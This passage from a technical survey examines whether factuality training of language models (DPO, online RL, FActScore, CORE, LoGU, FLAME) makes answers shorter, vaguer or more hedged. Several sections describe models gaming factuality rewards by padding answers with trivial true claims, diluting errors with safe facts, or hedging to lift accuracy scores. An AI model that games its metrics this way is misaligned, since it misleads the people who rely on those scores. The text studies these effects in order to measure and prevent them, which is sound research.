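For long answers, they used online reinforcement learning with a reward of +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. A claim with probability p of being true then adds 2p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is above 0.6. Unlike the threshold under factual precision, this one doesn't depend on how accurate the rest of the answer is. Answers A and B from the running example tie at 15 points because 6 of B's 10 extra claims are correct.

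A separate reward model estimated these scores during training. The better version was trained on Llama-2's own fact-checked samples, so it rarely overestimated the score of an answer about an unfamiliar subject. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, using this version raised the share of true facts from 47 to 64 percent in biographies and from 45 to 80 percent in plot summaries. At every level of unfamiliarity, the model produced at least as many true facts as before and far fewer false ones.

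The printed examples get vaguer as the subjects get more obscure. For the film *The Whales of August*, the ordinary model's answer includes a town, two characters and the actresses who play them, with some errors. The tuned model's answer includes only that two elderly sisters live together in Maine.

### Two actors in *FLAME*

*FLAME* claims a similar pattern for a model trained with DPO. The paper compares biographies of Marianne McAndrew, a little-known American actress, and Ji Sung, a popular South Korean actor. A model trained only on instruction-following pairs wrote at length about both and made many errors about McAndrew. The model trained with the full *FLAME* method wrote a detailed biography of Ji Sung and a shorter one of McAndrew.

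The McAndrew biography is weaker evidence than it seems that factuality training teaches a model to withhold what it doesn't know. It is about 160 words long, gives exact dates of birth and death, names three other films, and dates the film of *Hello, Dolly!* to 1964, five years too early. A model that withheld what it didn't know would have left out most of these details. The plain fine-tuned model, without preference training, also wrote a short biography of McAndrew, so the brevity of this one can't be credited to the factuality pairs. Two people are also too few to establish a pattern.

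### Does detail fall only where the baseline was wrong?

The way to separate selective withholding from general brevity is to take each claim in the untuned model's answer and check whether it survives in the tuned model's answer. Let r_s be the share of supported claims that survive and r_u the share of unsupported ones. If the tuned model only removes claims, its precision P′ follows from the old precision P:

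$$P'=\frac{P\,r_s}{P\,r_s+(1-P)\,r_u}$$

Precision rises whenever r_s is larger than r_u, even if both are low. A gain in precision therefore shows that the cuts weren't random, but r_s is needed to show how much correct information they removed. The table starts from answer B and assumes, for simplicity, that none of its 15 correct claims were guesses and that the other 5 all were.

| Tuned answer | Known claims kept (of 15) | Unknown claims kept (of 5) | Precision |
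|---|---|---|---|
| Same as B | 15 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Drops two claims in five at random | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Stops after ten claims (answer A) | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Drops mainly what the model doesn't know | 14 | 1 | 0.93 |

The last two answers remove the same number of errors and have similar precision, but stopping early omits six known facts, while selective withholding omits one. Stopping early looks partly selective only because later claims tend to be less reliable.

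Matching claims one by one also catches substitutions that don't show up in F, such as a known date replaced by a trivial truth. But it needs a control, because two samples from the same untuned model will differ in which facts they mention, and a claim may be missing by chance. A developer should first measure r_s between two untuned answers, then see how much lower it is after tuning.

Supported claims can also be lucky guesses, so asking the model about each fact separately, several times, would give a better idea of what it knows. Some training methods build on such estimates. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes CURE, which trains a model to assign a confidence level to each claim so that it can withhold the doubtful ones.

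### Vaguer claims

A model that is unsure of a detail can make the claim more general instead of dropping it. Goren and colleagues give the example of Google's Bard, which claimed in a 2023 demonstration that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Without "very first", the statement would have been true and still worth reading. In their comparisons, human and model judges generally preferred answers with generalised claims to the originals, although the strength of the preference depended on the model that wrote the answers.

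"Born in the 1950s" is the right answer only when a model can't reliably give the year. Factual precision doesn't fall when a model that could give the year gives the decade instead, because a correct decade and a correct year count the same.

*Conformal* methods make the trade-off between detail and correctness explicit by setting the amount of detail to meet a target error rate. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) split a GPT-4 answer into claims and remove those whose certainty falls below a threshold. To choose the threshold, they use prompts with checked answers. For each prompt, they find the lowest threshold at and above which all remaining claims are correct. With 99 prompts and a target of 80 percent, the final threshold is the 80th lowest of the 99. If new prompts resemble the old ones, at least 80 percent of the new answers will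 contain no errors, on average.

On FActScore biographies, this method raised the share of entirely correct answers from about 30 to 80 percent, and Mohri and Hashimoto report that it kept most of the original claims across their tasks. The guarantee alone doesn't preserve detail, because an empty answer counts as correct. How much text remains depends on how well the confidence scores separate true claims from false ones. If they do this poorly, the method has to delete many true claims to reach its target.

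Jiang, Liu and Van Durme apply the same kind of calibration to vagueness, choosing how far to widen a claim instead of whether to delete it. They report that, with their method, a 7-billion-parameter model was more accurate than GPT-4o on a set of difficult factual questions. Their measure deliberately doesn't penalise general answers, so the smaller model may have scored higher by giving vaguer answers. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) also adjusts the precision of each claim separately and notes that accepting or rejecting a whole response is too coarse.

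### What CORE discounts

CORE, the scoring method from Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, is meant to stop trivial claims from raising precision. It weights claims after they are extracted and before they are checked. The developer or a language model first lists statements that would be true of almost any subject, such as "X is a person" or "X is famous". A second model then estimates how probable each extracted claim is given those statements. The claim's weight is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a claim that follows from "X is a person" has a weight near zero.

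CORE then selects the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another. It drops claims that the generic statements already imply, and the checker scores only what remains. If an answer says both "born in the 1950s" and "born in 1955", the second implies the first, so CORE keeps only one, favouring the exact year because it is less probable.

CORE greatly lowers the scores of deliberately empty text. The version of Mistral trained to write obvious statements scored 83.0 percent under plain FActScore and 36.2 percent with CORE, while ordinary Mistral answers fell only from 54.0 to 49.6 percent. In another test, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues made about half of the supported claims in some biographies false, then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals under FActScore, but never with CORE.

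CORE is less useful against moderate vagueness. If an answer says only "born in the 1950s", CORE has no more specific claim to keep instead, and the decade doesn't follow from "X is a person". CORE would therefore keep the claim and count it as much as an exact year, because its weights determine which claims enter the score but don't scale the credit each one earns. Goren and colleagues' measure of information does distinguish the decade from the year, because fewer people match the year. Either measure could be used to rank preference pairs, but both papers tested their measures on finished answers.

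### Hedged claims

Hedging keeps a detail but weakens the model's commitment to it. If someone was born in 1955, "possibly born in 1951" is false as a claim about the year but defensible as an expression of doubt. Its effect on precision therefore depends on whether the scorer counts it as an error, accepts it or ignores it.

For short answers, *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) avoids the problem by checking only whether the correct answer appears in the text. Hedging therefore doesn't affect the score, and "possibly 1955" scores the same as "1955" whether or not 1955 is correct.

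*LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) scores hedges in long answers separately. Its training data comes from the model's own fact-checked answers. In the chosen version, an auxiliary model rewrites some false claims as admissions such as "I am not sure when she was born". One kind of rejected version hedges true claims and leaves the false ones unchanged. The tuned model therefore learns where to hedge, which ordinary verification-ranked pairs don't teach directly.

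The main score, factual accuracy, leaves out hedged claims. A second score checks the hedges by asking the model a short question about each doubtful fact. A hedge passes if it concerns a specific detail and the model gets the question wrong. The table shows Mistral-7B-Instruct before and after both stages of training. The column that counts hedges as failures is calculated from the average claim counts.

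| Prompts | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Hedged claims after | Accuracy without hedges (%) | Accuracy if hedges count as failures (%) | Hedges that pass (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 17.7 → 12.3 | 27.9 → 6.5 | 6.3 | 38.8 → 65.4 | 38.8 → 48.9 | 80.7 |
| LongFact | 28.4 → 21.8 | 4.6 → 2.1 | 5.4 | 86.2 → 91.3 | 86.2 → 74.6 | 54.6 |
| WildHallu | 20.8 → 18.9 | 8.3 → 3.5 | 4.5 | 71.5 → 84.4 | 71.5 → 70.3 | 61.8 |

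Whether accuracy rose or fell on two of the three sets depends on the scoring rule. Counting an honest admission as a failure is too harsh, but leaving it out lets a model improve its score by hedging anything it might get wrong. The pass rate is a useful check on this. Hedging was wasteful on LongFact, where nearly half the hedges failed the check and the model lost about 6.6 correct claims per answer to remove 2.5 incorrect ones. Much the same behaviour was well targeted on biographies, where most of the original claims were wrong and the model lost 5.4 correct claims but removed 21.4 incorrect ones.

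Readers seem to want a moderate amount of hedging. In Yang and colleagues' study, human evaluators found answers most helpful when training aimed for hedges in 20 percent of claims, and less helpful when it aimed for 60 percent.

Another approach is to score a hedge by its effect on the reader. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) trains Llama-2 7B so that people who read its answers make well-calibrated forecasts on related questions. The training uses proper scoring rules, such as squared error, which give forecasters the best expected score when they report the probability they believe. If a claim has a 60 percent chance of being right, a reader who trusts it completely has an expected error of 0.40, and one who gives it 60 percent has 0.24. If the claim is certain to be right, the reader who gives it 60 percent has an error of 0.16, and the one who trusts it completely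 has none. Needless hedging therefore worsens the score, as it should. However, many of the model's statements were explicit percentages, and it is less clear how readers would interpret "possibly".

Without special training, a model's hedges are a poor guide to its errors. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found hedges in 24.7 percent of wrong answers and 11.1 percent of right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0 percent of the time, and unhedged ones 40.2 percent. Discarding every hedged answer would therefore cut the error rate only from about 44 to 40 percent. If a scorer ignored hedged claims, precision would rise slightly, but most errors would still be counted.

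### Does factuality tuning make models vaguer or more hedged?

Preference training can teach a reward model to favor hedging. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a reward model was trained on pairs in which the politer response was chosen. The chosen responses happened to contain 37 percent more hedges than the rejected ones. After training, the correlation between the model's preferences and the difference in hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26. But these pairs were unrelated to factuality, and the chosen responses were also 29 percent longer.

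The nearest before-and-after measurement of vagueness is *PRISM-X* (2026), which found that fine-tuning on people's preferences raised the specificity of answers by 0.46 on a scale of 1 to 10. With length held constant, specificity was also the strongest predictor of which answers people liked. Factual precision doesn't reward specificity, so tuning on it could make answers vaguer.

There seems to be no published count of hedges or rating of specificity before and after tuning a model on verification-ranked pairs, only single examples such as the Greta Gerwig biography that lost its dates. There is direct evidence that such tuning reduces the number of claims, but the case that it also makes answers vaguer or more hedged rests mainly on argument.

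## Does filtering the pairs remove the confound?

One remedy is to discard unsuitable pairs before training, without changing the score or the loss. Developers have filtered pairs by length, overall quality and the size of the gap in precision. The share of prompts removed ranges from less than a tenth to apparently about half. It's hard to tell what the filters achieve, because the main experiments trained only on filtered pairs. In the pairs that remain, the preferred response can still be the one that says less.

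### Matching lengths

Chen and colleagues accept a pair only if it meets two conditions:

$$P_c-P_r>0.1,\qquad \left|1-\frac{l_c}{l_r}\right|\le 0.1$$

Here P is factual precision, l is length, and the subscripts c and r stand for chosen and rejected. The chosen response's length must be within 10 percent of the rejected one's. Among the qualifying pairs for a prompt, they keep the one with the largest precision gap. They report no run without the length condition.

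The two conditions together removed fewer than one prompt in ten. Ten samples give 45 possible pairs, and only one has to qualify for the prompt to be kept. If the lengths of the answers have a standard deviation of about 20 percent, about 12 of the 45 pairs meet the length condition. The filtering does narrow the precision gap, because the best and worst of the ten answers may differ too much in length to form a pair.

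Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was first trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the most precise of ten samples for each prompt, chosen without regard to length, and then by DPO on the length-matched pairs. The table gives precision and supported claims for the original model, after SFT and after DPO. The win rates compare each tuned model with the original.

| Benchmark | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Win rate after SFT → after DPO (%) |
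|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0 → 75.1 → 79.7 | 36.8 → 26.2 → 32.4 | 55.7 → 47.2 |
| FAVA | 48.3 → 62.1 → 70.5 | 30.7 → 18.5 → 26.6 | 49.0 → 33.7 |
| Alpaca Fact | 60.2 → 70.1 → 79.2 | 30.7 → 22.9 → 33.9 | 43.1 → 32.5 |
| Biographies | 25.9 → 36.5 → 46.6 | 10.3 → 8.9 → 12.1 | 56.5 → 48.3 |
| Factory, hard prompts | 22.2 → 26.6 → 50.9 | 7.8 → 7.1 → 16.4 | 54.9 → 30.1 |
| FactBench, hard prompts | 53.3 → 65.1 → 79.7 | 28.3 → 21.3 → 33.0 | 47.0 → 35.0 |
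| Average, as published | 45.0 → 55.9 → 67.8 | 23.5 → 17.5 → 25.7 | 51.0 → 37.8 |

(The original model's six counts of supported claims actually average 24.1, slightly above the published 23.5.)

The length filter may not account for all of the difference between the SFT and DPO stages. SFT on the most precise samples, whatever their length, cut supported claims by about a quarter, and DPO on length-matched pairs then raised them by almost half. But SFT also taught the model to reason before answering, in a cautious style. The prompt that produced the samples includes instructions to give as many specific details as possible, but its worked examples omit uncertain details or make them vaguer. In one example, the reasoning leaves unresolved whether two or six people died and uses "multiple casualties" instead. Some of the detail lost during SFT may come from imitating that caution.

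DPO can also raise the number of supported claims without a length filter, as it did for Tian and colleagues' plain Llama-2 7B model. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) ranked biographies by FActScore and reported removing only ties. After DPO, supported claims per biography rose from 27.4 to 29.2 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 33.9 to 35.8 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while unsupported claims fell from 6.0 to 4.3 and from 5.4 to 3.2, respectively. These gains may not be reliable, because the test used only 44 biographies and Tian and colleagues had found a small loss of supported claims with the same Llama-2 chat model. Still, a rise in supported claims after DPO isn't enough to establish that a length filter worked.

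The low win rates after DPO point to a different problem, which a length filter does not prevent. The judge preferred the original model on all six benchmarks, even on the four where the tuned model made more supported claims. The win rate fell least on biographies and LongFact, where DPO added the fewest supported claims. On the hard Factory prompts, supported claims more than doubled and the win rate fell by 25 points. One possible explanation is that many of the added claims were true but irrelevant, which is how Chen and colleagues explain low win rates in their online experiments.

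The filter may also leave some of the length confound in place. If most chosen responses are 5 percent shorter than the rejected ones, every pair can pass the filter and the data will still favour shorter responses. Park and colleagues' dialogue experiment suggests that even a gap this small can grow large in training. A developer could remove the gap by keeping as many pairs where the chosen response is longer as pairs where it is shorter.

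Chen and colleagues also don't specify whether the filter counts the reasoning text as part of a response's length. If it does, a response with 400 words of reasoning and a 200-word answer matches one with 350 words of reasoning and a 300-word answer. The totals differ by less than 8 percent, but the first answer is a third shorter than the second.

### Matching claims

Even a perfect length match does not remove the claim-count confound. Suppose one response has 300 words and 15 claims, 14 of them correct, and another has 310 words and 30 claims, 24 of them correct. The lengths differ by about 3 percent and the precision scores (0.93 and 0.80) differ by 0.13, so the pair passes both conditions. Yet the chosen response makes half as many claims as the rejected one and contains ten fewer correct claims.

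The same rule could apply to the number of claims, T, instead of the number of words. If two responses make the same number of claims, the more precise one must contain more supported claims and fewer unsupported ones. This remains true with a 10 percent tolerance, as long as the precision gap exceeds 0.1:

$$F_c=P_cT_c>(P_r+0.1)(0.9\,T_r)=F_r+(0.09-0.1P_r)\,T_r$$

P_c can't exceed 1, so P_r must be below 0.9 and the last term is positive. The chosen response therefore always has more supported claims than the rejected one. A similar calculation with T_c at its upper limit of 1.1 T_r shows that the chosen response always has fewer unsupported claims. The thresholds that Chen and colleagues chose for words would guarantee both results if developers applied them to claims.

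A claim-count filter also discards some good examples. Suppose one response makes 14 claims, all correct, and another makes the same 14 plus six errors. The shorter response leaves out only mistakes, which is what a model should learn to do, but the filter drops the pair because the counts differ by 30 percent. A detail-level filter would keep it, because that filter requires the chosen response to have at least as many supported claims as the rejected one and no more unsupported claims. The table compares the rules on this pair and three others, with invented word counts.

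| Chosen, correct / all claims | Rejected, correct / all claims | Words | Length filter | Claim-count filter | Detail-level filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 / 10 (answer A) | 15 / 20 (answer B) | 120 and 240 | Drops | Drops | Drops |
| 14 / 15 | 24 / 30 | 300 and 310 | Keeps | Drops | Drops |
| 14 / 14 | 14 / 20 | 170 and 240 | Drops | Drops | Keeps |
| 18 / 20 (B, corrected) | 15 / 20 (B) | 240 and 240 | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |

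The detail-level rule may still be too strict. A response that removes four wrong guesses and one true fact fails the rule, although most readers would probably accept that trade. A developer could allow the loss of one or two true claims. Neither claim-based filter detects vague claims, so a vaguer response can still win.

These filters need no extra fact-checking, because the pipeline already has F and T for every response. But the counts are noisy. With 20 claims, a 10 percent tolerance is two claims, and an extractor can easily miss or add that many. Chen and colleagues did not test either filter, and *FLAME* doesn't include one. Liu and colleagues' coverage-controlled preference mining, developed for hospital summaries, targets the same problem.

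### Matching quality

*FLAME* filters pairs by comparing how well the two responses follow the instruction. The fine-tuned Llama-2 70B model rates each of its own responses three times on a scale from 1 to 5, and the pipeline averages the ratings. The pipeline pairs the most and least factual of four responses, and discards the pair if their average ratings differ by more than 0.5. If each rating is a whole number, the rating totals of the two responses in a pair that is kept differ by at most one point.

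The rating guidelines reward answers that cover much of the question, so a very sparse response should lose points. But the model doesn't count facts when it rates, so responses with 10 and 20 claims could both get a 4. The rule also discards pairs in which the more factual response is much more helpful, although these should be among the best training examples. A one-sided rule would keep them and discard only pairs in which the more factual response is much less helpful.

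This filter discards more data than length matching. It left 3,315 pairs, while another method of building pairs, apparently without the filter, gave 6,340, so the filter seems to remove about half the prompts. One reason is that *FLAME* tests only one pair per prompt, whereas Chen and colleagues can choose any of 45.

Even with the filter, DPO on factuality pairs alone reduced the model's supported claims by a little over one per answer on both biographies and FAVA. *FLAME* gives no results for the unfiltered pairs, so the loss might have been larger without the filter.

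Training on both factuality pairs and pairs ranked by instruction-following preserved more detail. The table shows the results when *FLAME* added factuality pairs to the instruction-following pairs, starting from two different models. The ordinary model was trained on human-written answers, while the factuality-aware model was trained on the pre-trained model's own answers for prompts that call for facts. Each cell gives the number of supported and unsupported claims per answer.

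| Starting model | Biographies | Alpaca Fact | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.6 / 35.0 → 23.7 / 30.3 | 22.9 / 34.6 → 23.1 / 28.7 | 28.1 / 26.8 → 27.1 / 23.3 |
| Factuality-aware | 24.0 / 28.7 → 25.9 / 28.5 | 21.6 / 28.8 → 24.1 / 25.5 | 25.4 / 22.0 → 29.0 / 22.2 |

The factuality pairs mostly removed errors when training began from the ordinary starting point. When it began from the factuality-aware starting point, they added two to four supported claims on all three prompt sets, and errors changed little on two of them. Win rates hardly moved in either case, rising from 50.0 to 51.7 percent in the first and from 50.4 to 51.2 percent in the second.

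Joint training probably offsets the bias in the factuality pairs rather than removing it. Training the ordinary model on instruction-following pairs alone lengthened its biographies by 22 percent. Adding factuality pairs then shortened them by 7 percent, while answers to general instructions stayed the same length. The balance depends on the mix of pairs. *FLAME* drew evenly from the two kinds during training, although it had more than five times as many instruction-following pairs.

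Two other ways of building the factuality pairs made no clear difference. One used every pair of responses with a precision gap of at least 0.2. The other ranked responses by a composite score, the instruction-following rating plus five times the precision. One rating point therefore offsets 0.2 of precision, so answer B would beat answer A if the judge rated B one point higher.

| Ranking and selection | Pairs | Win rate (%) | Biography precision (%) |
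|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, best against worst | 3,315 | 51.7 | 44.9 |
| Precision, all pairs with a large enough gap | 5,126 | 50.7 | 45.0 |
| Composite score, best against worst | 6,340 | 50.1 | 45.1 |

A difference of one or two points in win rate on 805 test prompts could easily be due to chance. It's also unclear without claim counts whether the composite preserved more detail.

Another experiment in *FLAME* filtered sentences instead of pairs. A model set aside sentences that contain no facts to check, such as "Of course", before precision was computed. Biography precision after joint training fell from 45.0 to 42.9 percent, although the filter should have made the ranking cleaner. Supported claims rose by 1.8 per biography and unsupported ones by 6.5. *FLAME* attributes this result to mistakes by the model that sorted the sentences.

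### Correcting the order of the pairs

In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) use GPT-4o-mini to label each response in general preference pairs as factual or hallucinated. Their method, F-DPO, swaps the two responses if the preferred one is hallucinated and the other is factual. It does not control for length or number of claims.

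Giving each response a single label can favour short responses more strongly than scoring by precision does. Under the labelling prompt, a response counts as hallucinated if it contains any error. If each claim is independently correct with probability 0.95, a response with 10 claims has no errors 60 percent of the time, but one with 20 claims has none only 36 percent of the time. A long response with one mistake can therefore lose to a short one with none. Vague or incomplete responses also count as hallucinated, which partly offsets this bias because a very sparse answer should fail too.

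F-DPO also changes the loss. With m for the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, the new loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{F\text{-}DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m-\lambda\,\Delta h)\big)\right]$$

Δh is 1 if the chosen response is factual and the rejected one hallucinated, and 0 otherwise. With β at 0.1, a pair whose m has reached 30 has a weight of only 0.05 in the gradient of ordinary DPO, because the model already ranks it correctly. In F-DPO, with λ at the recommended value of 100, the same pair still has a weight above 0.99 if Δh is 1. The model therefore keeps learning from every difference between the two responses, including any difference in length.

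Chaduvula and colleagues tested seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. For Qwen3-8B, the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored as hallucinated fell from 42.4 to 8.4 percent. They report no lengths or claim counts, but the judge's helpfulness score, which takes completeness into account, rose for all seven models on their own test prompts. The answers are therefore unlikely to have shrunk severely, although a judge can miss a moderate loss of facts. They also describe the tuned answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, as more cautious and concise.

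### Wider gaps and more pairs

Yuan and colleagues tested whether filtering for a wide precision gap gives better training pairs. They divided their biography pairs into groups with gaps of up to 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.2, and above 0.2, then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on equal numbers from each group. The middle group gave the best results on tasks other than biographies. The researchers suggest that a gap measured against Wikipedia may have little to do with the model's knowledge.

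Keeping only pairs with wide gaps also tends to select responses with few claims, because their scores are noisier. If every claim has an 80 percent chance of being verified, two responses with 15 claims each will differ by more than 0.2 in precision about 11 percent of the time, and two with 30 claims each about 4 percent of the time. Yuan and colleagues did not compare the number of claims in their groups, so it's unclear whether this affected their result.

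Adding more pairs did not reliably help either. As Yuan and colleagues increased the number of biography pairs, scores on biographies and FAVA soon levelled off, and accuracy on short factual questions fell sharply. Chaduvula and colleagues found a similar plateau with Qwen2.5-14B. The model scored 8.73 out of 10 for factuality when trained on half their data and 8.86 when trained on all of it, and its hallucination rate was the same. If these results carry over to other models, developers can discard half the pairs with a strict filter and lose little factuality.

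### Pairs that differ in a single fact

Developers can construct well-matched pairs instead of searching ordinary samples for them. For part of their data, Chaduvula and colleagues had a language model rewrite correct answers to include two or three subtle errors. The original and the rewrite should have similar lengths and claim counts, much like B and its corrected version. But the model being tuned didn't write these errors, so learning to avoid them may not help it avoid its own. The published results don't separate the effect of these pairs from that of the rest of the data.

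Yuan and colleagues built each pair around a single claim. They split biographies into claims, then asked the model several times whether each claim was true. When its answers disagreed, they paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Both answers concern the same claim, so neither can be preferred for covering less.

They did this because training on ordinary biography pairs barely improved factuality on other tasks. The model might have learned too little, or it might have learned irrelevant features such as vagueness. To find out which, they counted the tokens that the tuned model ranked higher or lower than the original model did. These tokens were less than a third as common in FAVA answers as in biographies, so they concluded that the model had learned too little. This test is poorly suited to detecting brevity, because stopping early can depend on a single token.

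Adding the single-fact pairs improved the average score across tasks for both models and all five training algorithms tested, but the effect on detail in long answers depended on the model. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the number of supported claims per FAVA answer rose slightly with four of the five algorithms. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it fell with all five, including from 29.2 to 25.4 with DPO. Pairs built from trivia questions about the same famous people also lowered the number of supported claims for Llama-3. Training on short answers may have shortened that model's long ones, even though the two responses in each pair match, but this wouldn't explain the Llama-2 result.

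The most closely matched pairs come from work on summaries. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) used beam search, which tracks several highly probable versions of a text at once. They paired the top version with the runner-up or with the output of greedy decoding. Two automatic metrics scored each summary's consistency with its source document, and they kept a pair only if both metrics preferred the same summary. This filter removed 27 to 37 percent of the pairs. They set no separate condition on length, but near-identical summaries seldom differ much in length.

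Similar pairs worked much better than dissimilar ones for BART, an older summarisation model. Before preference training, BART scored 61.9 on news articles on AlignScore, another consistency metric. Training on pairs of top versions and runners-up raised the score to 86.6, while pairing the top version with a random sample raised it only to 72.0. Ye and colleagues suggest that the random samples contained such obvious errors that BART learned little from them, so the benefit may not come from similarity alone. The agreement filter improved the score in 11 of 16 comparisons across models, datasets and kinds of pair.

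Even so, the tuned models apparently learned to leave things out. In seven of eight cases, GPT-4o-mini preferred the summaries the models wrote before preference training to those they wrote after it. When Ye and colleagues asked for its reasons, they found that the preferred summaries contained more detail, while the tuned models wrote more abstractly and dropped details that risked being wrong, some of which Ye and colleagues describe as unnecessary. They don't report how many claims the summaries contained, so it is unclear how much detail was lost.

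Even closely matched pairs can teach a model to omit details, because a single phrase can be the only difference between two summaries. If one says that police arrested three men on Tuesday and the other leaves out the day, the second is safer whenever the model is unsure of the day. The shared words largely cancel in the DPO loss, so most of what the model learns from that pair is to omit the day.

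## Does rewarding informativeness remove it?

The tuned summaries leave out the day of the arrest because including it doesn't raise the score. Another remedy is to change the score so that including true details raises it. Researchers have mostly tested this in online reinforcement learning, where the model writes new answers throughout training and software scores each one. Each update makes answers that score above average more likely and the others less likely.

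The same scores can rank sampled answers for preference pairs, but DPO uses only the order of two scores, so a bonus for detail matters only when it changes which answer wins. Online training also uses the size of the difference, and it scores new answers as the model changes. If added claims become unreliable, the score falls and training can correct this. However, the model can also find ways to raise its score that never appeared in the original samples.

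### Precision, detail and a judge

Chen and colleagues' offline pairs came with a length filter. For online training, they instead built a reward with three parts:

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu J$$

The first part is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The second rewards detail, and its logarithm makes each further supported claim worth less than the one before. J is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one written by the untuned model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

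The reward includes a judge because a true claim can be irrelevant. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked the model who Leon Wildes is. It answered that he is an immigration attorney, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses this reward as a baseline, also describes the detail and relevance terms as protection against overly short responses.

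The table gives averages over the six benchmarks used for the offline pairs. Online training started from the same fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. That model also served as the judge during training, and GPT-4o judged the win rates.

| Model | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
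| After supervised fine-tuning | – | – | 55.9 | 17.5 | not reported | 51.0 |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and judge | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Chen and colleagues write that optimising only for factuality taught the model to give much shorter and less detailed answers. Yet in the run that used precision alone, the model made 30.0 supported claims per answer, more than either the untuned or the fine-tuned model. Chen and colleagues don't explain this contradiction.

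The extra 1 in the denominator may have helped a little. An answer with one claim, if correct, scores 0.50, while ten correct claims score 0.91 and fifty score 0.98. Amatya and colleagues point out that this term favours more claims at equal precision even when λ is zero. But the effect shrinks quickly as the number of claims grows. The fine-tuned model already made about 31 claims per answer, and at 70 percent precision, going from 31 to 40 adds only 0.005 to the reward. The extra 1 can stop a collapse to one-claim answers, but it is too weak to explain a gain of 12.5 supported claims.

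The terse starting point probably matters more. Nearly half of the gain only restored the supported claims that fine-tuning had removed.

The model can also raise its precision by diluting its errors. An answer with 10 correct claims out of 20 has a precision of 0.50, and adding 10 safe facts raises it to 0.67 without fixing any errors. When an answer's precision is low, almost any common fact is more reliable than its average claim, so rewarding precision can encourage longer answers. The win rate of 43.5 percent fits this explanation, and Chen and colleagues suspect that some of the added facts were less relevant to the question.

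Dilution is easier to see in the run with the detail term. Compared with precision alone, the model made 8.3 more supported claims per answer and only 0.4 more unsupported ones. Supported claims therefore made up about 95 percent of the net increase, a share more typical of general statements than of specific details. Chen and colleagues examined the answers and found that the model had added correct but less pertinent general statements.

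It's less certain that the detail term caused this. With λ at 0.01, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds 0.0024 to the reward, about the same as raising precision by a quarter of a percentage point. The paper gives one result per setting, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

The judge's preference counts for 0.1, as much as ten points of precision, and has a clearer effect. Adding it to the reward for precision raised the win rate from 43.5 to 54.4 percent, but lowered the number of supported claims by one and precision by 1.6 points. With λ also set to 0.1, supported claims rose to 44.2, but the win rate fell below 50 percent again. Chen and colleagues chose the version with λ at zero as their main model, so their best-known result involves no explicit reward for detail.

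That model's gains in detail varied by benchmark. Supported claims hardly changed on LongFact (36.8 to 37.2) or FAVA (30.7 to 30.8). On the hard Factory prompts, they rose from 7.8 to 20.2, which accounts for about two fifths of the total gain across the six benchmarks. GPT-4o preferred the untuned model only on Factory, where the tuned model's win rate was 47.1 percent.

Amatya and colleagues did not reproduce the gain in detail, but they trained for only about a tenth as many steps and used LoRA adapters. Supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9 per biography and from 20.0 to 18.1 on general factual prompts, while precision rose by 1.1 and 2.8 points. These results reflect the smaller training budget more than the reward. Adding the judge term made no measurable difference in their runs.

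They also counted "filler" claims, which are true but don't address the prompt, and found that the reward rose with the number of filler claims in a biography. Filler was common before training too. On general factual prompts, filtering out irrelevant claims removed 20 percent of the untuned model's supported claims and 25 percent of the trained model's. The real shares are probably smaller, because a human audit found that only 55 percent of the claims removed as irrelevant were actually irrelevant.

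### Requiring every claim to be correct

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025) uses a stricter reward, which is 1 if every claim in an answer is supported and 0 otherwise. Like F-DPO's label for whole responses, this favours answers with fewer claims. To offset this, the method subtracts up to 0.2 for low information density, as judged by a language model. An answer that only just covers the question gets the full penalty, one with some extra information gets half, and a rich answer gets none. Formatting errors reduce the reward by another 0.2.

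The density penalty is small compared with the penalty for an error. Suppose a model is certain of a bare answer, which earns 0.8, and could make it rich by adding claims that are each 95 percent likely to be right. With four added claims, the chance that all are right is 81 percent, so the expected reward is 0.81. With five, the expected reward drops to 0.77, so the bare answer is better.

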